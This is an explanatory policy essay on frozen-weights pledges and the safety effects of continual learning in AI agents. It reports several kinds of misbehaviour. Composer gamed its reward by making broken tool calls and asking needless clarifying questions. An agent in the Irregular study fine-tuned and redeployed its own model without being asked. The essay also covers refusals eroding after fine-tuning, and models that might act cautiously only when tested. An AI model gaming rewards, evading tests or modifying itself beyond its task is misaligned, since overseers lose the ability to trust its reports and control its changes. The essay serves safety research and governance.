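# Can AI Companies Keep a Voluntary Promise Not to Deploy Agents That Keep Learning?

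## What a promise to keep weights frozen would forbid

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose each step of a multi-step task, such as repairing a program or booking a trip. The model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next, as Transformer's general-audience article *Teaching AI to learn* explains. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little so that the model's outputs come closer to what its developers want. Deployment is the model's release into use.

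In most AI products, the model's weights stop changing before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers train a model, fix its weights, test the fixed version for dangerous abilities and other faults, and release it. They may collect users' reactions, but those go into a later version, which goes through the same steps. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company, which makes the Claude models, does not update the weights behind an existing model name and releases each new version under a new name.

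Continual learning, meaning lasting change in a system's behaviour from experience after release, can break that cycle. The Oxford essay illustrates its appeal with a hypothetical coding assistant that finished training in January. The assistant knows nothing of software libraries released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a firm's code after a hundred corrections. The worry about continual learning is that safety tests describe only the version tested. AI companies could respond with a frozen-weights pledge, a promise not to deploy agents whose weights change through use. Whether such a pledge could last and be checked depends largely on what it forbids.

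### One correction at four levels

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort AI systems by where they store the effects of experience. Everything a system carries over from the past, including earlier messages, stored notes and the weights, forms its internal state, z. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every date. The three kinds of learning differ in which part of z changes.

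Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent edits the wrong function, and the user replies that it should have checked the configuration file first. If the system is frozen in the full sense, the reply has no effect on how the agent handles later requests, and the user has to type the advice again.

With in-context learning, the reply stays in the context window, the text the model reads before producing each answer. The agent checks the file for the rest of the session, but the lesson doesn't carry over to the next one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context window.

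Storage-based learning gets past that limit by writing things down. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves corrections as plain-text notes in a folder on the user's machine, with one folder for each project. At the start of each session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and it opens the longer notes when it needs them. The advice about the configuration file now lasts until the user or the agent edits or deletes it, though it is not copied to other machines. Saving the note does not change the model's weights. Anthropic warns that Claude reads such files as context and may not follow them strictly.

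Parameter-based learning stores corrections in the model's weights. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this while the agent keeps working. A separate judge model reads the user's reply several times and grades the agent's last action as good, bad or neutral by majority vote. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint. The system then computes how the same model would have answered given the hint, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely without it. The system switches to the new weights at set boundaries, so no user waits for training to finish. In simulations with users from several professions, the agent came to match a user's preferences within about ten sessions.

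Once a lesson is trained into an agent's weights, it is not stored in any one identifiable place. A user can delete a bad note, and a company can remove a harmful document from a memory store, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

A frozen-weights pledge would forbid changes to an agent's weights but allow changes to what it stores. This is looser than Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition of "frozen", which excludes any system that remembers even the previous message. The pledge is also narrower than a ban on all changes at their parameter level, which would cover changes to how an agent's component models connect to one another. An agent could change those connections without breaching the pledge, provided its weights stayed the same.

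### A draft, and what it leaves open

In one sentence, the pledge might read:

> We will not deploy agents whose weights change automatically from their experience in use.

Two companies could sign a promise to keep weights frozen and mean quite different things by it. The meaning depends on five choices, and the biggest is probably which weights the promise covers.

Engineers rarely need to alter a whole model to change its behaviour. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the base model unchanged and adds a small adapter. For a matrix of base weights with d rows and k columns, the adapter adds the product of two smaller matrices, one d × r and the other r × k, where r is small. Training then changes r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalised models for phones, gives an example in which r is 16 and the base model has 1.7 billion weights. The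 adapter has 17.4 million weights, about one percent as many, and takes up 35 megabytes. One base model can be used with many such adapters.

An adapter one percent the size of the base model is enough to make a difference. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested personal adapters on tagging films as a particular user would. Accuracy rose from 46 percent with the base model alone to 67 percent with the adapter. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes an agent whose developers train only the adapter and keep the base fixed. If the pledge covered only base weights, a company could run an agent that learned continually and truthfully report that its base model had never changed.

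The wording also has to cover changes that do not look like training. In WASP, a second network reads a user's latest interactions and generates a new adapter in a single pass, with no training run for that user. It does this whenever the user's behaviour differs enough from what the current adapter predicts. A ban on "training after release" would arguably not cover this, but a ban on changing weights would.

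Built-in memory modules are harder to classify. *Titans* (2025) proposed a model with a component that stores information in its own parameters during use. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which rebuilt the design, describes that component as updating continuously while other learned parts stay fixed. If the component resets when the session ends, it works much like a context window, but if its contents carry over, the model is still learning in its weights. A sensible rule would cover every learned number that affects the agent's outputs and keeps its new value after the session. This rule would also forbid a phone from adapting its writing style to its owner, which few people would call dangerous.

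The word "automatically" is meant to exempt ordinary new versions. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly exclude new releases and extra training that a user orders, because neither is continuous adaptation to experience. But the distinction is less clear when new versions come out quickly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor trains on users' reactions to produce a new, tested checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as often as every five hours. It is not obvious whether such a process counts as automatic. If human approval were enough to make it not automatic, a company could comply by having an employee click to approve each new checkpoint.

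A better pledge would allow any update so long as the company tests each new version before releasing it to users. This would preserve the main virtue of the present cycle, which is that the company deploys the same model it tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every update ideal but infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. A softer rule would allow bounded updates, which keep a model within a set distance of the version that passed its tests. The Oxford essay lists such limits among possible responses and notes that none of these responses is fully developed. Someone would have to choose how to measure the distance, and a small change in the weights could still change the model's behavior a lot.

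Pacchiardi and colleagues note that weights can change separately for each user or centrally, in one model that everybody shares. A shared update spreads any harmful behavior the model has learned to every customer at once, but the company has only one version to test. Personal updates limit the harm to individual users but create many more versions. The ideal described in *LOCAL* (2026) is an agent that runs on the user's own device and adapts from every interaction without a break in service, and the WASP design keeps each user's history on the device for privacy. In such cases the company may never see the weights that its customer is using. Exempting personal adapters would make the pledge much easier to sign, but it would also exempt the versions that are hardest to inspect.

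The remaining choice is whether the pledge covers internal deployment, a company's use of its own models. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an online essay on language-model agents, argues that companies may well keep their strongest learners mostly in-house, share them with a few trusted partners, and release frequent snapshots to everyone else. Each snapshot's weights would be frozen when it shipped, so this arrangement would comply with a pledge about public products, even though the agents with the least predictable behaviour would be working on the company's own research and code. A pledge that also covered internal use would be harder to apply, because AI companies train models all the time, and an agent that does useful work while it learns can look like one more training run to outsiders and perhaps to the company itself.

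The same essay expresses the hope that companies will not publicly release agents with unbounded updates. This is much weaker than the draft sentence, since it would still allow companies to release agents with bounded updates and to use any learning agent internally.

### Stable, verifiable and path-specific

A promise is stable if companies keep it even after they have more to gain from breaking it. A company that avoids online weight updates while they work badly has given up nothing, so its restraint is poor evidence of what it would do once they worked well. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how the gain from breaking the promise could grow. It predicts that developers will release open-source agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread, and that companies that had held back would feel pressure to follow if those agents were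 clearly more capable.

A promise is verifiable if an outsider could detect a breach in time to respond. Timing matters because rivals have little left to protect if they discover the breach after the offender has taken their customers. Watching how a model behaves is unlikely to be enough to detect a breach. Anthropic warns that changes to the systems around a model, such as its safety filters or the software that routes requests, can slightly alter what users observe while the weights stay the same. A customer who notices a difference therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the weights have changed.

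Companies may break a promise even if rivals would notice at once, because the rivals may be unable to penalize them. A promise that nobody can check may still hold for years if nobody has much reason to break it.

The pledge is also a path-specific moratorium, meaning that it halts one route to a goal, here an agent that improves with experience, and leaves other routes open. Signatories could still train larger models, release new versions, lengthen context windows and give agents better notes. Other promises take effect when a model reaches some level of ability, however it got there. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example, about models that could help someone produce and release a weapon of mass destruction, with requirements that a frozen-weights pledge would not impose. A developer that could not keep such advice from determined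 users, or the weights from thieves, would not deploy or even store the model, and would probably have to pause further development as well.

How much companies would give up by keeping the promise depends on how well the permitted forms of learning work, and informed people disagree about that. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that readable forms of learning, such as text memory, will be enough to automate most white-collar jobs, in which case signatories would give up fairly little. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, which introduces the same series of essays, finds a strong case that some parts of effective learning need weight updates, because language models cope badly with large amounts of interrelated material in their context windows. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom the series quotes, goes further. He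 doubts that language models can invent one new field after another, and argues that if they can, they will need weights that keep changing. On that view, the promise would still allow companies to automate most office work but would rule out the kind of research agent they have the most reason to want.

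## Experiments on what learning after release does to safety

The reason not to deploy an agent that keeps learning is that any assessment of its safety would soon be out of date. If a government institute tests whether a frozen model can help someone build a biological weapon, its report stays valid until the company releases a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that the same report on a model that keeps learning becomes less reliable over time, because every conversation may move the model further from the version the institute tested.

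The model could also lose its safety training. Its tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights that later learning adjusts, and nothing shields the weights that matter for safety. Suppose users of a coding assistant often object to a refusal by saying that they test security for a living, and many of them are telling the truth. Giving way would usually please them, so a model that learns from user satisfaction would refuse less after thousands of such exchanges, even though nobody had attacked it. Constant retesting is an imperfect remedy, because the model might learn from the tests too and behave more cautiously whenever a conversation resembled one.

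*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, by the research group Aether, describes the problem as the loss of a last-mover advantage, because the company's safety work would no longer come last. For example, some developers remove dangerous material from the training data, but an agent that learns on the job could pick it up later. An attacker could also supply it piece by piece, so that no single item looked suspicious.

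Aether also sets out three routes by which an agent's goals might change:

- **Uncurated experience.** A company can choose its training data with safety in mind, but a learning agent gets much of its training from whatever job it is doing. People who sell for a living often become more manipulative, and an agent might too. In one of OpenClaw-RL's simulations, the agent learned to help a student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI.
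- **Reflection.** An agent that notices a conflict between its goals might replace them with one simpler principle, much as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. A learning agent could carry that conclusion into all its later work.
- **Spread between copies.** Agents that share memories or weight updates could pass goals to one another. Goals that involve long-term influence would have an advantage, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on.

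Nearly all the experimental evidence is about uncurated experience. The other two routes are still largely conjecture, and Aether acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view of how reflection would change an agent's values.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.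 The code alone therefore could not explain the effect, and the team suspected that the malice it implied was the cause.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of about 20 percent came from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and also tested 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each open model on secure code and another on insecure code, in two runs with different random seeds, and counted a model as affected only if the insecure-code version scored significantly worse. Only two of the 12 showed the effect in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

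The drop in alignment also tended to come late. In one run, the largest model had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, and its alignment scores fell only after that. Stopping early avoided the drop in five of the seven runs that showed it, while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance.

That result is encouraging, but early stopping did not always work. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this while keeping 90 percent of task performance. This was partly expected, because the test questions were themselves about safety and harm. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried other training schedules and found none that gave clearly better alignment once the model had learned its training data equally well. An agent that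 learns in use also has no natural last training step, so someone has to keep saving checkpoints, testing them and choosing one. This brings back much of the work that continual learning was supposed to avoid.

Later training on good examples can hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but when it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 percent. When they instead trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good examples, the rate with the coding format was only 0.41 percent, though still about ten times the rate without it. The mixture is probably closer to the experience of an agent at work, which would be mostly ordinary with some bad lessons. Such an agent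 could pass a routine retest and still give misaligned answers to other prompts.

A company that retested would also have to decide what to measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which kinds had worsened, so a limit on the overall rate could miss a large change in one kind.

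Preventing misalignment during training looks more promising in the laboratory. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking one small set of patterns in a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. To use this method, engineers would need to know which patterns to block before the model learned anything harmful.

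### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Ordinary data can also make a model less safe, though the damage is narrower than what Betley's team caused by deliberately training on bad examples. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, mostly with small adapters and 1,600 harmless examples each. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model carried out rose by at least ten percentage points.

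Training on general instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, while training on maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, originally complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests. It complied with between 34 and 59 percent after training on general instructions, and with no more than 1.4 percent after training on maths or medical questions. Chance also mattered, as runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed by as much as 26 points. A company therefore could not safely assume that an update was harmless because a similar one had been.

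Refusals can weaken quickly. In the runs that Cao and colleagues tracked over time, about two-fifths of the total rise in harmful compliance came in the first 25 of 200 steps. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues report that some models that had refused almost all harmful requests answered up to 85.7 percent of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent, so a company that monitored only the quality of ordinary answers might notice little wrong.

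The same research gives some reason to think the damage can be repaired. Cao and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to each original model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers still worked on all 138 altered versions when they read the activity at the end of the request. The distinction was still present in the models, but their behaviour no longer reflected it. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a few safety examples can restore refusals. Better training methods can also prevent some of the damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes one that preserved refusals much better than standard adapter training when models learned from maths problems, with competitive results on the maths.

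### From one training run to months of use

All of these experiments are one-off training runs. Pacchiardi and colleagues call such results empirical analogues of what continual learning might do, and they expect gradual learning to create more opportunities for the same failures. They also cite a less serious unintended side effect, in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often.

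Live learning could harm safety less than the training in these experiments did if a company made very small updates, mixed safety examples into each one and stopped when safety scores fell. It could also do more harm, because an agent's answers affect what users say next, so a slight change in its behavior can produce new training data that reinforces the change. A fixed dataset can't reproduce that loop. Cursor has already found reward hacking in its coding product, meaning that a model raised its score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure.

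The fine-tuning studies therefore show that a little ordinary training can undo safety training, but not how often this would happen in use. Some evidence suggests that small changes add up. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) trained a model on a sequence of tasks through one shared adapter and measured how much this disturbed its internal activity on unrelated material. For maths, the disturbance rose from 45 to 97 percent over the sequence. The paper studied general ability and did not test refusals.

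### Drift through weights, memory, tools and workflows

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied systems that are closer to agents in use because they generate much of their own experience. They compared how changes to four parts of an agent affect its safety.

One experiment on weight updates tested models that invent coding tasks, solve them and train on the results. Every model tested became less safe, although the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. When two small models trained this way for 200 steps, checks every ten steps showed a gradual decline in safety. After training itself, a separate agent that operates a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing links, as it had at first.

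In the text memory experiment, a coding agent worked through 50 software problems in three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. Its weights did not change. The agent then received requests for malicious code, with the saved strategies in its context window. Refusals fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The prompt containing the strategies also urged the agent to use strategies from earlier successes, so the wording may account for part of the fall in refusals.

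Memory could also make an agent unsafe suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It inferred that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety score collapsed at round 60. In a larger test, the researchers gave seven leading models misleading past experiences written by hand. In more than 60 percent of cases, several of the strongest models chose actions that had worked before but harmed the user or the business. None of the models did so without the memories. The test shows how easily bad memories mislead a model, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary work would create them.

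The tool results partly reflect carelessness, not just drift. Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it on a more sensitive one acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. Even the best model refused only 7.28 percent of the time when asked to adopt outside software with malicious code hidden in it. The workflow experiment did compare the agent's refusals before and after a change. A program spent 20 rounds rearranging the agent's working steps to improve its coding, and its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The final workflow combined three answers, which tended to favour the most detailed one, even when the details were harmful.

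Shao and colleagues then tried a simple fix for each part.

| Part that changed | Safety measure | Without the fix | With the fix | The fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers | 59.5% | 62.75% | Extra safety training |
| Text memory | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 54.4% | 66.9% | Telling the agent to treat memories as references, not rules |
| Tools | Refusals of outside code with hidden malware | 7.28% | 69.0% | Telling the agent to check the code first |
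| Workflow | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 5.6% | 13.1% | A safety instruction at the combining step |

The rows in the table come from different models and different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. Still, no part of the agent was reliably safe to change in these tests, and quick fixes left much of the problem in place.

### An agent that retrained its own model

In all these studies, people set up the learning process. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an agent that started one on its own. The same open-weight model powered a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into an invented query language and got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the system,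 without mentioning training.

The agent identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself. Agents were more likely to propose this when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or files hinted at training, though they completed the whole update less reliably. Irregular also showed that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it, and could lose a refusal it had learned.

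Retraining was unusually attractive in this setting because the model did not know the language and the agent had everything it needed to teach the model. Most customers' agents have no such access to the model that runs them, but agents inside an AI company might. A company that signed the pledge could accidentally break it by giving a maintenance agent too many permissions. The remedy would be ordinary access control, with separate approval for any new model.

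### Are weight updates worse, or only harder to undo?

The pledge treats weight updates as more dangerous than text memory, but the experiments don't show that weight updates make an agent behave worse. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a coding agent's refusals fell by nearly half while its weights stayed fixed. A fair comparison would give the same model the same experience as notes and, separately, as weight changes, then run the same safety tests on both versions, but none of these studies did that.

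Notes are easier to read and reverse than weight updates, which is a stronger reason to treat the two differently. If the weights are fixed, deleting everything the agent has stored returns it to the version the company tested. If the weights have changed, the company can restore an old checkpoint, but it loses everything useful the model has learned since. With notes, it can remove one bad lesson and keep the rest. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models, recommends memory for this reason and would reserve weight updates for stable patterns, with tests around each update. It also warns that memory without a policy is "uncontrolled persistence". Aether adds that a filter can check what an agent wrote down, but with weight updates it can check only what the agent saw.

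Readable notes can still have effects that are hard to predict. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, scores the parts of an agent by how hard they are to govern:

> g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe it. Tallam's illustrative values give 0.90 for weights and 0.61 for memory. This order depends on Tallam's assumption that memory changes three and a half times as often as weights. If weights changed as often as memory, their score would be 3.15. If they changed half as often as Tallam assumes, their score would be 0.45, below memory's. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that frequent updates are a large part of the worry.

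Tallam also ran a small experiment on partial reversal. An agent's written self-description told it to be careful. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's score on a scale of decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0, then fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change survived because of the memories. Deleting them as well might have reversed the change fully, but someone would first have had to realise that they were the cause.

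Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that both kinds of learning may be hard to forecast. Tiny differences in early experience could grow into large ones, and stored notes could reinforce themselves by influencing what the agent retrieves and writes next.

On balance, the evidence supports preferring text memory because people can inspect and remove it, but gives much less support to the idea that text memory is safe. It also suggests that the distinction between weights and notes is only a rough guide to risk. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* found that writing new knowledge into a memory table inside the model, with the other weights frozen, disturbed unrelated material only slightly. A strict pledge covering every learned number would forbid that design along with the riskier ones.

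### Safety reasons to let agents learn

A frozen agent keeps its faults as well as its safety training. When a company discovers that its agent mishandles some new situation, it often changes the written instructions and leaves further fixes to the next version. Aether suggests that quick retraining could fix such problems more robustly. It also imagines companies giving a learning agent a little character training (training in the values and manner they want) before each daily release, which might counteract drift before it builds up. The idea is plausible because Guo and colleagues found that a few examples can restore refusals. But Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment, so a repaired model can look better than it is. Aether is also unsure whether methods that teach skills well after release would teach good values equally well.

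Lasting memory might also make agents easier to question, because an honest agent that remembers what it did last week can explain it rather than guess. Text memory provides this benefit without weight updates. Daily character training needs new weights, but a company could test each day's version before release. These benefits therefore support a pledge that permits tested updates more strongly than they support letting weights change unchecked.

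Text is very easy to copy, a disadvantage that weights lack. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which studies agents that learn through an external memory while their weights stay frozen, reports that the accumulated memory transfers from one model to another. This is convenient for a business that wants to change models, and it avoids the new safety tests that every weight update would require. But harmful lessons could transfer the same way. Aether describes an agent that reproduces by starting new agents with copies of the files that define its personality, which doesn't require stealing any weights. Aether is more worried about shared memories that nobody can read, but a pledge to keep weights frozen would do nothing to stop agents from reproducing this way.

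## What companies deploy today, and what frozen weights cost them

In late 2026, the typical commercial agent still has fixed weights and keeps what it learns as text. Transformer reported in January that this was true of the leading models, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of ChatGPT, which recalls a user's name by looking it up in its context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay from 2026, describes the usual arrangement, in which software condenses past conversations into a profile of the user and adds it to the context window at the start of each new conversation. When a long task fills the window, the agent compresses hours of work into a few thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

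More recent products extend this approach to the rest of the agent. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes a tool that uses records of an agent's work, experts' comments and test results to propose and rank changes to the agent's instructions, skills and model. In November, Microsoft was still offering the tool only as a preview, along with options for training. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) points out that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for example by learning which tool to choose or how to check that a task is finished.

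No AI company appears to have publicly promised to keep its agents' weights frozen. Anthropic's policy of giving each new version a new name comes closest, but it would allow a new version every hour. No leading developer appears to have announced an agent whose weights change during each user's conversations.

This is probably due more to technical difficulty than to restraint. When developers train a finished model on something new, it tends to lose what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some people at the leading companies expect to solve it soon. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

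Companies also have reason to be wary of models that learn from the public. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had led it to post racist messages. Some of those posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so the episode is weak evidence about the risk of weight updates. Still, the risk would be similar today. Transformer warns that ill-intentioned users could easily make a model racist if it updated every time it got feedback.

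### A new version every five hours

The clearest exception to the usual practice is Composer, Cursor's coding model, whose weights can change several times a day in response to its users. Coding models normally learn in simulated programming environments. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor trains on live use instead because developers can simulate a computer much more faithfully than the person using it.

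At the start of each cycle, software records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards, which are scores for how well the model did. Its training system then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, whereas an adapter would leave the base model frozen. Cursor runs its test suites on the new version to check for significant regressions, and if the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

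Cursor updates its model quickly because training works best on data from the same version that is being trained. Older data make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor had to test each version for a week, it would have to update far less often or train on stale data.

Cursor measured the results with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the outcomes. With Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are useful for a busy product, but modest. The tests also don't show how much Cursor would have lost by saving up the same reactions for a monthly release, which one would need to know to estimate what a company would give up by keeping the pledge.

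Composer also found ways to cheat. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, such as by sending a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures.

In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since part of its reward came from the edits it made. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the editing rate would have dropped steeply.

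Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because people who need working code will complain. That is a fair point about bad code, but it is less reassuring about harm to others, since a user who makes a dangerous request has no reason to complain when the model complies.

The draft pledge, read literally, probably forbids this process, since most of the cycle could run with little human judgement. Pacchiardi and colleagues' exclusion of provider releases would permit it. HunterJay's essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* shows the weakness of that exclusion. HunterJay argues that if the time between releases shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour, the result would be functionally identical to continual learning.

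A pledge that allowed tested updates would work better in this case. Cursor could keep its five-hour cycle if its tests covered safety as well as coding. Cursor does not mention safety tests in its account of the process, and it says monitoring caught the excess of questions. It would have more testing to do if it tailored Composer to particular organisations, an idea it is exploring.

### How much agents learn without new weights

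The pledge is easier to keep when agents gain less from new weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents with fixed weights gain from experience in six kinds of work, including sales forecasting, software engineering and poker. Each is a series of related problems with a hidden pattern that the agent has to discover.

In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some list prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of what the agent learned wrong.

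A strong model may do well at such tasks without learning anything. To isolate learning, the researchers compared each system's performance when it kept its past experience with its performance when it started afresh on every problem. They then calculated its gain:

> gain = (s − f) / (m − f)

Here s is the average score with experience, f is the average score when starting afresh, and m is the highest possible average. For example, a system that scored 0.40 afresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a maximum of 1, would have a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent.

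The best system gained about that much, and it used the simplest method, which is to leave the whole history in the context window.

| How the agent kept its experience | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Notes that the model writes and revises | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones | Not tested | 20.2% |
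| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | Not tested | 8.6% |
| The developer's own coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |

Dedicated memory systems mostly did worse than plain context, though Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4 at about the same cost. ACE was the most expensive system, at $62.80 per run against $18.40 for plain context with the same model. Asawa and colleagues found that memory systems often introduced false generalisations and outdated beliefs. Agents also tended to hold on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. On three of the six kinds of work, including software engineering, even the top-ranked system learned very little.

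The researchers did not test any system that updates its weights, so the results do not show how much of the missing three-quarters such a system would recover. The models also date from spring 2026, and newer ones may use their experience better. On the other hand, each series had only tens of problems, which suits plain context. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a growing record slows an agent down and makes relevant details harder to find, and it concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments.

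*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares text and weight updates, mostly on one small model with 8 billion weights. It tests eight methods on several kinds of change, and none did best on all of them.

One test used monthly copies of Wikipedia to see whether a model could learn changed facts without losing unchanged ones. The best method for learning the new facts was GEPA, which leaves the weights alone and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, keeping the versions that score best. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. The score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, with SDFT, which trains the weights on new material while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers.

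SDFT did better when the model had to build up skills. The researchers trained the model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA improved its financial accuracy by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. SDFT also did well at predicting from a company's annual report whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. As the model trained on one year of reports at a time, SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62 percent, while the text methods' accuracy fell.

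Written playbooks and fine-tuning both helped with chains of tasks in an email application, where each step depended on the one before. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40 percent. But the fine-tuned model had learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts, so these results are not a fair comparison of the two approaches.

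The paper concludes that text methods alone are not enough in most of the settings it studied, which suggests that a company that never retrained its models would give up a lot. But the main weight-based methods trained in separate stages, with an evaluation after each one. A company could do the same and release every stage as a tested new version, so these results are a stronger argument against a ban on retraining than against a pledge that allows tested updates.

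### Titans, Hope and the price of personal weights

Companies would give up more by keeping the pledge if models could update their weights while answering. Google researchers have proposed two designs that do this, Titans and Hope, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains how they work.

In Titans, only a small built-in memory network changes during use. As the model reads, it turns the text into pairs of keys and values, roughly labels and the content filed under them. The memory tries to produce each value from its key. A large error means that the text was surprising, and the memory adjusts its own weights to reduce the error. In symbols:

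> Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)
>
> Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

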